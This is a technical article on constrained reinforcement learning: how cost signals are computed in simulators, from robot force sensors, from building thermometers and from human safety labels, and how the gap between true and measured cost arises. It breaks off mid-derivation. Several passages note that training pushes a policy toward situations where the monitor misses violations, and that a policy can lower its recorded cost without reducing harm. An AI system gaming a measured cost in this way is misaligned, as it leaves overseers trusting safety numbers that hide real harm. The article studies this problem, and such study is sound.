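# Where cost signals come from when constrained reinforcement learning leaves simulation

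## Constrained reinforcement learning and the cost a simulator supplies

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. The rule it uses to pick actions, now usually a neural network, is its policy. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures how far a step or an episode violates a safety requirement. It also adds a budget, which is the highest average cost the policy may incur. Training then searches for the policy that earns the most reward while staying within the budget.

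Researchers have mostly studied constrained reinforcement learning in simulators, which can compute the cost directly. The program that moves a simulated robot stores the position of every wall and every fragile object, so a few lines of code can check whether the robot has hit one. There is no such program for a robot arm in a kitchen, a car in traffic or a language model in conversation. Their designers have to get the cost from another source, and any such source will sometimes be wrong.

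### The problem in symbols

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Altman set out in a 1999 book. At each step $t$ the system is in some state, the policy $\pi$ picks an action, and the environment returns a new state, a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. An episode ends after $T$ steps. With $d$ for the budget, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

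The problem is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost is at most $d$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means an average over everything random in an episode, including the starting layout, the environment's response and the policy's choices. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form, with any number of cost functions and a separate threshold for each.

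Some researchers discount the cost, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) uses $\gamma = 0.99$. A violation at step 500 then counts for less than a hundredth of the same violation at step 0, so a discounted budget mostly limits early harm, which may not be what the designer wanted.

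### Why the cost stays out of the reward

Designers could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every violation and run ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agent can still earn more reward by committing violations. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designers choose an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

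In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out a practical problem with penalties, which is that no formula turns a desired safety level into a penalty that designers could check before training. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may prevent the system from learning anything. They add that a penalty that produces good behaviour by the end of training does not keep the system safe during training.

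A fixed penalty can also fail to pick out the best policy that a constraint allows. Suppose a courier robot has two routes. The fast one earns a reward of 10 and incurs a cost of 50, while the slow one earns 4 and incurs no cost. With an average cost budget of 25, the best permitted policy takes the fast route in half of all episodes, for an average reward of 7. If the budget is replaced by a fixed penalty $w$ per unit of cost, the fast route scores $10 - 50w$ and the slow one 4. Below $w = 0.12$ the robot always takes the fast route and incurs double the permitted cost. Above 0.12 it always takes the slow route. At exactly 0.12 the two routes and every mixture of them score the same, so the robot has no reason to choose the half-and-half policy. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, proves a similar result for a one-dimensional problem,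 where each penalty coefficient either breaks the limit or over-satisfies it and worsens the objective.

Specifying the reward and the cost separately has other advantages. A cost function for hitting a human applies whatever the robot is building, as Ray and colleagues note, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another. Safety requirements also tend to have a threshold below which reducing the cost further brings little benefit. That threshold can be set as the budget in a constrained problem, but a weighted sum of reward and cost doesn't include one.

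Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) go further in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, arguing that the separation prevents reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly written reward to score well while doing harm. This seems partly right. Under a binding budget, a policy cannot offset extra violations with extra reward, but it can still lower its recorded cost without reducing the harm it does if the cost is badly written or badly measured. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that constraints may only move the specification problem from one function to another. They answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions. This fairly answers the objection that people cannot write down every danger, but it doesn't address errors in the data.

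### The Lagrangian method

Most of the systems in this field find their policy with some version of the Lagrangian method, which lets the penalty move during training. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the policy's expected total reward and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The method combines them into one score,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the current price of a unit of cost. The policy moves to raise $L$ and the multiplier moves to lower it. When the policy overspends, the bracket is positive and a larger $\lambda$ lowers the score. When the policy underspends, the bracket is negative and $\lambda$ drifts back towards zero. Training goes round this loop:

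1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and the measured cost at every step. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for their simpler robots, which is 30 episodes.
2. Replace each step's reward with $r_t - \lambda c_t$, holding $\lambda$ still.
3. Improve the policy on that penalised reward with an ordinary algorithm. A common choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps.
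4. Average the total cost per episode over the batch and update the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\big).$$

Girstl and colleagues give the update in this form and apply it at the end of each episode. The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, $d = 25$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. A batch that averages 65 units of cost raises $\lambda$ to 0.9, and a second batch at 45 raises it to 1.1. If the policy then learns to keep to 15, $\lambda$ falls to 1.0. The maximum with zero stops $\lambda$ from going negative, which would reward the policy for violating the constraint.

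The loop's theoretical guarantee covers the best reward but not the policy that earns it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best multiplier recovers exactly the reward of the best constrained policy, provided that some policy stays strictly under budget. In the courier example, the score at $\lambda = 0.12$ is $4 + 0.12 \times 25 = 7$, the true optimum. But every policy has this score, including the one that always goes fast, so the score can't identify the best policy. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) traces the difficulty to this mismatch between the policies that maximise the Lagrangian and those that solve the constrained problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also warns that the optimal multiplier may be uninformative about the optimal policy.

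Girstl and colleagues write that the approach will converge to the optimal policy given infinite data, but a zero gap does not guarantee this. In the courier's case, $\lambda$ would hover around 0.12 while the robot switched between routes. Its average cost over many rounds would be near 25, but the policy on any given day could have a cost of 50.

Ray and colleagues tested this loop on 18 simulated tasks, with three random seeds each and an exact cost from the simulator. They scaled the results so that plain PPO, which ignores cost, scored 1 both on reward and on the amount by which it overshot the budget. On that scale, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier overshot by only 0.026 and kept 0.24 of the reward. Constrained policy optimization, a rival algorithm that calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update, kept 0.784 of the reward but overshot by 0.593. On the tasks with a four-legged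 robot, PPO with the multiplier earned essentially no reward. The Lagrangian method thus cut the overshoot to a few per cent of plain PPO's, though on hard tasks it may do so by sacrificing nearly all the reward.

### Where Safety Gym gets its cost

Those 18 tasks belong to Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. Ji and colleagues later rebuilt and extended it as Safety-Gymnasium, partly because the software connecting the original to its physics engine had stopped receiving updates. One task, Goal1, shows where the numbers come from.

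A small robot drives around a flat arena towards a goal marker. Eight circular hazards and one vase are scattered around the arena, and the simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode. The formula on Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page makes the reward at each step proportional to how much closer the robot has come to the goal, with a bonus on arrival. When the robot arrives, the goal moves to a new location. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

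Safety Gym calculates the cost from coordinates that its physics engine already stores for every body in order to simulate the scene. *engine.py*, the source file that builds the environments, uses them to measure the straight-line distance on the ground between the robot and each hazard. If the robot is within a hazard's radius, the cost for that step is 1. Otherwise it is 0. For example, if the robot is at (0.40, 0.10) and a hazard's centre is at (0.55, 0.30), the distance is 0.25. This is inside the file's default radius of 0.3, so the cost is 1. The simulator returns the cost to the training algorithm separately from the reward and the robot's observations.

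No instrument on a real robot could copy that check directly. A hazard in this world is a circle on the ground with no physical substance, so a bumper would pass through it without registering anything. The policy never sees the coordinates either. It gets local readings from a simulated lidar, in a ring of 16 ranges for each kind of object. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, the default lidar type loops over every object of a class to fill in the readings, and the lidar for vases detects only vases. A real laser scanner returns distances to surfaces, and someone still has to work out which of those surfaces are vases.

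The cost is exact with respect to the rule as written, but the rule contains choices. OmniSafe, a library of constrained learning algorithms, includes code for these tasks that sets the hazard radius at 0.2, which would have given the step in the example a cost of 0. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation lists a graded version in which the cost increases as the robot goes deeper into the circle, whereas the original default is a flat 1. For tasks in which touching a vase does count, the code in *engine.py* ignores very small movements, because simulated vases sink slightly into the floor and would otherwise appear to move without being touched.

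In Goal1, the vase carries no cost, so the robot can knock it across the arena in every episode and still finish with a total cost of zero. If the designers wanted to protect the vase, the true cost (the harm they mean to limit) would differ from the measured cost (the number the algorithm receives), even in a simulator with perfect information.

### What the budget promises

Ray and colleagues set $d = 25$ for every task. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost of 0 or 1 per step, a policy within budget spends on average at most 2.5% of its time doing something the simulator counts as unsafe, which is a weaker guarantee than that the robot is safe.

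The constraint limits the average cost per episode. A policy that spends 25 steps of every episode in a hazard meets the budget, and so does one that avoids hazards for 39 episodes and spends all of the fortieth inside one. Designers who care about the difference can use other constraints within the same framework. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level and on the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes, though their own experiments use the plain average.

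The average also covers only the training distribution of layouts, robots and physics, so it does not measure cost in a warehouse with narrower aisles. It also leaves out the training period, when the policy may have exceeded the cost limit for a long time while the multiplier was rising. Ray and colleagues therefore separately report the average cost per step over the whole of training.

Finally, the guarantee applies only to the measured cost. The multiplier update uses the measured cost and $d$, and the penalised reward also uses the measured cost. The algorithm never uses the true cost, so an unrecorded violation affects neither $\lambda$ nor the policy.

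### The gap between true and measured cost

For a yes-or-no cost the size of this gap has a simple exact expression. Let $c_t$ now stand for the true cost at step $t$, 1 if the step is really unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and let $\hat c_t$ be the measured cost, also 0 or 1. The two can disagree in two ways. In a missed violation the step is unsafe and the record shows it as safe, so $c_t(1-\hat c_t) = 1$. In a false alarm the step is safe and the record shows it as unsafe, so $(1-c_t)\,\hat c_t = 1$. Multiplying out confirms that, at every step,

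$$c_t = \hat c_t + c_t(1-\hat c_t) - (1-c_t)\,\hat c_t .$$

Add this up over an episode and average over episodes of the same policy. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

$$\text{true expected cost} = \text{measured expected cost} + \text{expected missed violations} - \text{expected false alarms}.$$

If an episode has 30 unsafe steps and a monitor catches 22 of them but wrongly flags 3 safe ones, the measured cost is 25. Adding the 8 missed violations and subtracting the 3 false alarms gives the true cost, $25 + 8 - 3 = 30$. This relation holds regardless of why the errors happen or whether they are independent. If training succeeds in keeping the measured cost at or below $d$, the true cost is at most $d$ plus the missed violations minus the false alarms, and how much this bound can differ from $d$ depends on the error rates.

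Both error terms depend on the policy, because a different policy visits different situations, in which the monitor may be better or worse. An error rate measured on last month's policy is therefore weak evidence about the error rate on this month's, and training changes the policy in whatever direction lowers the measured cost.

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learn a cost function from an evaluator who marks whole stretches of behaviour as safe or unsafe. They prove that their ideal classifier can err only by marking safe behaviour as unsafe. The true cost therefore cannot exceed the learned cost, so any policy within budget on the learned cost is also within budget on the true one. The proof assumes that the evaluator never overlooks an unsafe moment and that the feedback covers every state. The guarantee does not extend to the neural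 network that approximates the ideal classifier.

### Sources of cost outside the simulator

Chirra and colleagues use driving to show why designers cannot simply write the simulator's check for the real world. A full cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, take account of every nearby car and pedestrian, and settle questions on which reasonable people differ. In practice the number comes from one of four kinds of source, or from a mixture of them:

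- A physical sensor, such as a force gauge or a thermometer, gives a reading that software compares with a limit.
- Human labellers look at recorded behaviour, or read a model's answers, and mark what they consider unsafe.
- A learned classifier, trained on examples that often come from such labellers, predicts the verdict for behaviour that nobody has reviewed.
- A rule checker decides from recorded data whether the system broke a formally written rule, such as a speed limit.

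Many systems called "constrained" use none of these during training. Ray and colleagues described it as typical to train "mostly or entirely in simulation", though they expected a shift towards training in the real world. Such a robot learns its policy against the simulator's exact cost, and engineers then copy the finished policy onto hardware. Even if the policy stayed within its cost budget in the simulator, violations on the real floor go uncounted unless somebody builds a way to count them. A video of the robot avoiding obstacles is evidence about the policy's transfer to hardware, but not that anyone can obtain a cost signal there.

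Wendl and colleagues are among those who continued training on the machine itself. They took a policy from a simulator and improved it on a remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five runs, the car ended up earning roughly twice the reward of the initial policy and stayed within its safety budget throughout. The experiment used motion capture, which tracks an object's position from outside it. This provides something close to a simulator's list of coordinates, with some delay, as long as the car stays in the space the system covers.

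## Physical sensors on robot arms and in building cooling

Outside a motion-capture room, a robot arm has to measure harm with its own sensors. Some arms have a force/torque sensor in the wrist, between the last joint and the gripper, that measures how hard the gripper pushes on whatever it touches. Designers still have to convert its readings into a cost, and each step of the conversion affects which violations count.

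### From a force reading to a cost

Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, describe the whole conversion. They simulate an arm that inserts a peg, meshes gears and threads a nut, with a limit of 5 or 10 newtons (N) on the force at the wrist. The cost comes from that force in three steps:

1. The simulator computes the wrist force 120 times a second and smooths it with a low-pass filter. Each filtered value is a quarter of the new reading plus three quarters of the previous filtered value.
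2. The program keeps every eighth filtered value, because the policy acts only 15 times a second.
3. It subtracts the limit from the size of the force and multiplies any excess by the length of the step:

$$c_t = \max\big(0,\; \lVert F_t\rVert - F_{\max}\big)\,\Delta t, \qquad \Delta t = \tfrac{1}{15}\ \text{s}.$$

With a 5 N limit, a reading of 7 N costs 2/15, or about 0.13 newton-seconds, and a reading of 4.9 N costs nothing.

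The first two steps can hide a short impact. Suppose the arm touches nothing except for one 20 N impact that lasts a single update, or about 8 milliseconds. The filter reduces it to 5 N at that update and by a further quarter at each later update. If the impact falls at the start of an eight-update period, the recorded force is 0.67 N. If it falls at the end, the recorded force is 5 N, which equals the limit but doesn't exceed it. The cost is therefore zero in both cases, although the impact was four times the permitted force.

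This simulated signal is also cleaner than a real one. The policy observes the force with random noise of 1 N on each axis, but the cost uses the noise-free value. With the noise included, the measured force would average about 1.6 N, a third of the stricter limit, even when the arm touched nothing.

Other designs use less of the force sensor's reading. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains an arm to push a wooden block and reduces the force to a yes-or-no signal with a threshold of 50 N, because force sensors are hard to calibrate. This signal enters the reward during training in simulation. On the real arm, the sensor informs the policy and drives a corrective motion, and a separate limit on joint torque triggers an emergency stop. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich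 Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) counts only the force along the direction of insertion. Its simulated pegs go in at an angle, which the paper says produces large sideways forces, but the measured excess does not include them. The policy completes 85.8% of insertions without exceeding the limit on force along the direction of insertion, compared with 50.1% for a controller with fixed settings.

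A limit on the size of a force alone may be too simple. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), recommends also limiting how fast the force changes and its total over time, with different limits for different surfaces and phases of a task.

### Where the limit comes from

For a peg or a gear, the designer chooses a limit that the part can withstand. For people who work beside industrial robots, an international standard applies, ISO 10218-2. ISO (2025) published its second edition in February of that year. The new edition includes ISO/TS 15066, which was previously a separate document on collaborative robots, The Robot Report notes. *More safety for humans and machines*, a page from the industrial sensor maker SICK, describes the central element as a set of biomechanical limits on the force and pressure that a collision may put on a person.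 These limits matter most for arms that work by "power and force limiting". IBF Solutions explains that such arms usually have no safety fence, so they can come into contact with people.

The ISO standard does not cover healthcare, household products or service robots that the public can approach, so the designer of a kitchen robot has to find a limit elsewhere.

Research papers don't always use the standard, even for collaborative arms. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets its limit at 50 N, as the point beyond which contact with a hand causes discomfort, and cites research on modelling contact forces for the figure. A limit in newtons also doesn't account for pressure. A wrist sensor gives the same reading whether the arm applies 50 N through a square centimetre of rubber pad or through a screw tip of 5 square millimetres, but the pressure is 50 N/cm² under the pad and 1,000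 N/cm² under the screw tip.

### Noise near the limit

Suppose the limit is 50 N and an arm presses with a steady true force of 47 N, which is safe. The sensor's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 N. A reading exceeds 50 N only if the error is above 3 N, or 1.5 standard deviations, which happens 6.7% of the time. If an episode has 100 independent readings, the chance of at least one false alarm is

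$$1-(1-0.0668)^{100}\approx 0.999 .$$

The effect of this noise depends on how the designer defines the cost. If each reading above the limit adds 1 to the cost, the measured cost averages 6.7 when the true cost is 0, and a budget of 25 would leave room for that error. A cost that adds up the excess force is even less sensitive, since noise contributes about 0.06 N per reading. But if the cost is 1 whenever the peak reading of the episode is above 50 N, 99.9% of these safe episodes count as violations.

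With such a peak cost, a Lagrange multiplier would rise until the policy pressed more gently. To keep false alarms to 5% of episodes, the true force would have to drop to about 43.4 N, or to 42.2 N with 1,000 independent readings per episode. A faster sensor would therefore reduce the force the policy could apply, even if the stated limit stayed the same.

Averaging the readings reduces false alarms but can hide real peaks. If software averages them in blocks of four, the standard deviation falls to 1 N and the chance of a false alarm in the episode falls from 99.9% to 3.3%. But if a real spike to 56 N lasts for one reading and the other three in its block are 47 N, the average is 49.25 N and the spike would usually pass as safe. Designers who define a cost on peaks therefore need to decide how long a peak must last to do harm, and choose the filter to match.

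The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Real errors often persist from one reading to the next, which makes false alarms rarer but averaging less useful. If the sensor has drifted and reads 4 N low, its readings will still average about 49 N when the true force is 53 N.

### ContactRL

The 50 N limit in ContactRL applies to a UR3e, a small collaborative arm, as it picks objects such as screws out of a person's open palm. The robot can't avoid touching the hand, so Mulkana and colleagues try to keep the contact gentle. They train the policy in a simulator, where a 0.5 kg flat plate stands in for the hand.

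Although they compare their method with constrained algorithms, they put force into the reward. Their formula has one case for forces below the limit and another for forces above it, but both simplify to $50 - F$, where $F$ is the contact force in newtons. An extra newton therefore lowers the reward by the same amount at 10 N as at 60 N, and the limit has no effect. The policy also gets a bonus of 500 for reaching the object. With their final weights, these two terms give 580 for a grasp at 10 N and 480 for one at 60 N, so a grasp that breaks the limit still earns most of the reward. A separate cost and budget should prevent this kind of trade.

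The policy nevertheless learned to be gentle. With a reward for reaching alone, 52% of simulated episodes exceeded 50 N. Adding the force term cut this to 13%. The final version, which gave force more weight and also rewarded smooth motion and smaller steps near the hand, had a violation rate of 0.2%. The paper's abstract gives its success rate as 87.7%, and the results table has 87.17%. (The paper counts one violation in 1,000 episodes, which would be 0.1%.)

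A Lagrangian version of the same learning algorithm also had one violation, the same 0.2% rate, but succeeded in only 55.6% of episodes. Constrained policy optimization had a violation rate of 2.41% and succeeded in a third of episodes. The advantage over the Lagrangian method is therefore a higher success rate, and one violation each is too few to rank the two on safety.

For the real arm, Mulkana and colleagues added a separate filter that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. They put the moving mass at 0.93 kg, which gives a speed limit of about 0.8 metres per second. The filter doesn't use the force sensor, and it scales down any faster command without changing its direction.

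The energy limit keeps the force under 50 N only if the contact is soft enough, though they present it as a guarantee. If the hand behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$ that absorbs all the energy $E$, the peak force is $\sqrt{2Ek}$. With $E = 0.30$, this reaches 50 N at a stiffness of about 4,200 newtons per metre, and a contact twice as stiff would produce 71 N. The calculation also leaves out any push from the motors after contact.

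In the hardware tests, twelve people each held out five objects in two positions, three times each, for a total of 360 handovers. The wrist sensor recorded peak forces below 10 N in every handover and below 7 N in 95% of them. The sensor was used only for evaluation here, since the policy had learned from simulated force. Participants were told to be careful, and some adjusted their hands to help the gripper, which in separate tests came within a centimetre of its target only half the time. The tests are good evidence that the policy and filter together were gentle with cooperative adults, but they don't show how much each contributed.

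### A force budget that permits violations

Bagci and colleagues did give constrained algorithms a force cost, calculated with the excess-force formula above. They trained policies with constrained policy optimization, a Lagrangian method, and FOCOPS, which first finds the best constrained update and then fits the policy network to it. All three algorithms received the ordinary task reward, which already contains a small force penalty, and a budget for average excess force per episode. The budget was 18% of the excess that an unconstrained policy had produced on the same task.

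FOCOPS did best of the three. The table gives its results at the 5 N limit, with 640 test episodes per task. The last column gives results for a policy with no cost budget whose actions pass through the paper's filter.

| Task | Budget (N·s) | FOCOPS: average excess (N·s) | FOCOPS: episodes above 5 N | FOCOPS: task success | Filtered policy: success with no reading above 5 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
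| Peg insertion | 0.436 | 0.034 | 163 | 35.9% | 78.0% |
| Gear meshing | 2.332 | 0.252 | 563 | 67.2% | 94.7% |
| Nut threading | 6.643 | 2.239 | 638 | 89.5% | 61.4% |

FOCOPS stayed well under its budget on every task, yet on nut threading it exceeded 5 N in 638 of 640 episodes. This was possible because a budget of 6.643 newton-seconds allows the robot to press 1 N too hard for more than six seconds of a 30-second episode. The paper then scores every method on whether it ever exceeded the limit, although the baselines' budget did not require them to stay below it. A budget near zero would have made the comparison fairer, but it might also have stopped the baselines from learning the task. The Lagrangian method already failed this way on peg insertion, where it never exceeded 5 N but also never inserted a peg.

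### Runtime safety filters

The filter in the last column is the action projection named in the paper's title. It relies on the arm's controller behaving like a spring. The policy chooses a target position, and the controller pulls the gripper towards it with a force that grows with the distance. At the nominal stiffness of 565 newtons per metre, a target 1 cm inside a solid surface produces a push of 5.65 N. The filter calculates which targets keep the force within the limit and moves any other target to the nearest permitted one.

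The filter's calculation does not match the measured force exactly, so Bagci and colleagues leave a margin. In peg insertion, the gap between measured and calculated force stayed below 0.646 N for 99% of slow-contact readings and below 0.133 N for 99% of readings in free space. They subtracted both values and a further 0.005 N from the 5 N limit, which gave the filter a limit of 4.216 N. Designers could lower the threshold of a learned cost in the same way.

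Stopping the arm after a high reading is much less effective than the full filter. With a simple gate that reacted once the previous reading had crossed a threshold, at least 632 of 640 episodes still exceeded 5 N. Much of the force in a collision comes from the arm's speed before contact, so the full filter also limits the approach speed. Removing that limit raised the peg-insertion policy's violations from zero to 770 in 1,920 episodes.

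A policy that trains behind a filter comes to depend on it. In the main tests, the filter altered between 94.6% and 99.4% of decisions, and when the researchers removed it from the trained policies, at most 0.9% of episodes succeeded within the force limit. A low measured cost is therefore a result of the policy and filter together. The filter in turn depends on exact knowledge of the controller, which the simulator could supply because all of these tests ran in simulation. When the filter used nominal settings instead of the true ones, success within the limit on peg insertion dropped from 97.6% to 32.4%.

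The safe-exploration method of Wendl and colleagues includes a filter that uses the cost signal while the robot is running. The filter adds the episode's cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost if a cautious backup policy takes over after the next action. If the total reaches the budget, the backup takes over immediately. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 18, the main policy would continue if the forecast were 6 but not if it were 8. If the sensor had missed 5 units of cost, the recorded cost would be 13 instead of 18, and the main policy would stay in control with either forecast.

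### When the arm has no force sensor

Force sensors can cost more than a cheap arm. *FACTR 2* (2026) describes a way to estimate force from the electric current in the motors, which most arms already report. Multiplying the current by a constant for each motor gives the torque, or turning force, at a joint. Some of that torque moves the arm's own weight and overcomes friction. A neural network learns to predict this part from ten minutes of motion in which the arm touches nothing. Subtracting the prediction from the total leaves an estimate of the torque from contact.

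The researchers tested the estimate on an expensive Franka arm, which has built-in torque sensors. During contact, the estimate differed from the sensor reading by 0.547 newton-metres on average, compared with 1.471 for a standard method without learning. At a joint half a metre from the point of contact, an error of 0.547 newton-metres corresponds to about 1.1 N at the gripper, which is about 2% of a 50 N limit but more than a fifth of a 5 N limit. The researchers couldn't run the same check on a $2,500 arm because it has no torque sensor.

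The researchers use the estimate to let human operators feel contact through a remote control and to train policies that imitate those operators, but not as a cost. An error in the motor constant matters little for these uses because the software rescales the signal anyway. It matters a great deal for a limit in newtons, because a constant that is 10% too low makes a 55 N push read as 49.5 N and pass the check. If the estimate happened to read low on motions unlike those in the ten minutes of data, training would also tend to push a policy toward them.

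*FACTR 2* uses two thresholds to decide when contact begins and ends. Contact starts when the estimated torque rises above the higher threshold and stops only when it falls below the lower one, so noise around a single value doesn't create a string of false contacts. This method would also work well for a cost signal.

Cameras are another substitute. Designers can have a vision-language model judge the images, or they can use depth cameras to predict collisions from geometry. In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) start from a point cloud, the set of 3D points that a depth camera measures on visible surfaces. They train a policy in simulation with a constrained algorithm whose cost is 1 whenever the simulated arm hits something. Further costs cover excessive speed and, in one mode, a tool that comes too close to an obstacle.

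The real arm has no such collision check. A second network, the safety critic, uses the point cloud and joint positions to estimate the risk of a future collision on a scale from 0 to 1. A precise conventional controller issues the final commands when the risk is below 0.8, and the learned policy takes over above 0.8 to avoid the obstacle. The critic's output determines which controller runs the robot but is never used to train the policy. It would also be an odd cost signal, because a high value means that a collision may be coming, not that one has happened.

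In simulated tests with 50 trials per condition, the system never hit a static obstacle. It hit one moving at 0.2 metres per second in 6% of trials and one moving at 0.4 in 36%. A simpler avoidance method that knew the obstacle's exact position and shape collided in 2% and 18% of trials at those speeds. When that method had to estimate the shape only from visible points, it underestimated the size of half-hidden obstacles and collided in 78% and 82%. Lee and colleagues also found that software for deleting the robot's own body from the point cloud sometimes deleted the obstacles closest to the arm too, which are the most dangerous to miss.

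### Temperature limits in building cooling

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a live deployment of sensor-based limits in air conditioning. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane did the work at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Their system controlled the chiller plant, which cools the water that cools the air. Every five minutes it received 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, and chose 12 settings. The reward was the negative of the energy used.

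Limits on the settings themselves were easy to enforce, because the program never proposed a forbidden value. The 24 limits on sensor readings were harder, since a temperature responds to a decision only later. For each of these limits, a group of neural networks learned from past data to predict the highest reading over a fixed period ahead, or the lowest where the limit was a minimum. At each step the program drew 100,000 candidate actions and kept those for which

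$$\mu + \alpha\,\sigma \le u ,$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction, $\sigma$ is the spread between them, $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution and $u$ is the limit. Take a made-up limit of 7°C with $\alpha = 1$. The program would keep an action with a prediction of 6.6°C and a spread of 0.3, and discard one with the same prediction and a spread of 0.5. From the rest it usually took the action with the lowest predicted energy use, after allowing for uncertainty, and occasionally tried another to gather data. The networks retrained every day.

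This arrangement has no Lagrange multiplier and no budget for average cost. Luo and colleagues could tolerate a few small violations but found it very hard to get specific penalty values for them. They also couldn't guarantee that future readings would stay within the limits, so they designed the system to respect the limits if its predictions were right, and adjusted it by hand when necessary.

These limits are defined on peaks, so noise affects them as in the force example. If a steady temperature produces 12 readings with a noise of 0.2°C, the highest reading will average 0.33°C above the true temperature. The networks learn this higher value, so they are slightly too cautious about an upper limit.

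A faulty sensor is more serious. If a thermometer reads 1°C low, the networks learn to predict the same low readings, and the program accepts actions that break the true limit. The spread $\sigma$ doesn't reveal the fault, because all the networks learned from the same bad readings and their predictions will agree. Catching it requires a second thermometer or an engineer who notices that the building is warm.

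The system had protections outside the learned model. The building's management software checked each action and could change it. When no candidate passed the filter, control went back to the existing rule-based controller, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes. These protections limit the damage from a bad prediction, but they help with a faulty thermometer only if they don't rely on its readings.

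Luo and colleagues measured the savings by alternating daily between the learned system and Trane's controller, so that both faced similar weather. The learned system used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building while satisfying the system's constraints, as measured by each building's own sensors.

Four years later, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still classes the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one that cools Google's data centres, which would be a much larger deployment. The survey does not count the data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller is more than predictive control.

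## Safe and unsafe labels on recorded behaviour

People can usually recognise a risky overtake in a recording, although a sensor such as a thermometer can't detect one. Some methods therefore have people label recorded behaviour as safe or unsafe, as others have them label harmful text, and train a classifier on the labels to supply the cost. One such method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) by Chirra and colleagues, uses the learned cost in the ordinary Lagrangian loop. Its proof about the true cost can be used to work out the effect of wrong labels.

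### From segment labels to a cost for each step

RLSF alternates between collecting labels and training:

1. The evaluator watches a recorded episode, which the program then cuts into segments of equal length.
2. The evaluator marks a segment unsafe if any state in it was unsafe, however briefly. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because people are less consistent when they have to judge how much of a segment was bad.
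3. Every step inherits the label of its segment.
4. A neural network learns to predict the probability that a step is safe. A step costs 1 if this probability is below one half, and 0 otherwise.
5. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier updates the policy, using these costs and a known budget.

The third step is crude, since one unsafe step in a 500-step segment causes the 499 safe ones to be labelled unsafe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ is safe, the segment is safe with probability $\prod_t p_t$. The exact loss is therefore $-\log \prod_t p_t$ for a segment marked safe and $-\log\big(1-\prod_t p_t\big)$ for one marked unsafe.

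This loss works badly on long segments. An untrained network gives each step a probability of about 0.5 of being safe, and over 500 steps the product is about $3\times10^{-151}$. The network therefore already rates the segment as almost certainly unsafe, so an unsafe label barely changes the network, even though it hasn't learned to identify which step was unsafe. Chirra and colleagues measured the gradients, the signals that adjust the network, and found that they quickly vanished or exploded.

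They replaced $1-\prod_t p_t$ with $\prod_t (1-p_t)$, which makes the loss for an unsafe segment

$$-\sum_t \log(1-p_t).$$

This surrogate loss treats every step of an unsafe segment as unsafe. It is never smaller than the exact loss, because the chance that at least one step is unsafe can't be lower than the chance that all of them are. Its minimum has a simple form. If a state and action occur $g$ times in segments marked safe and $b$ times in segments marked unsafe, the best estimate of their safety is

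$$p^* = \frac{g}{g+b}.$$

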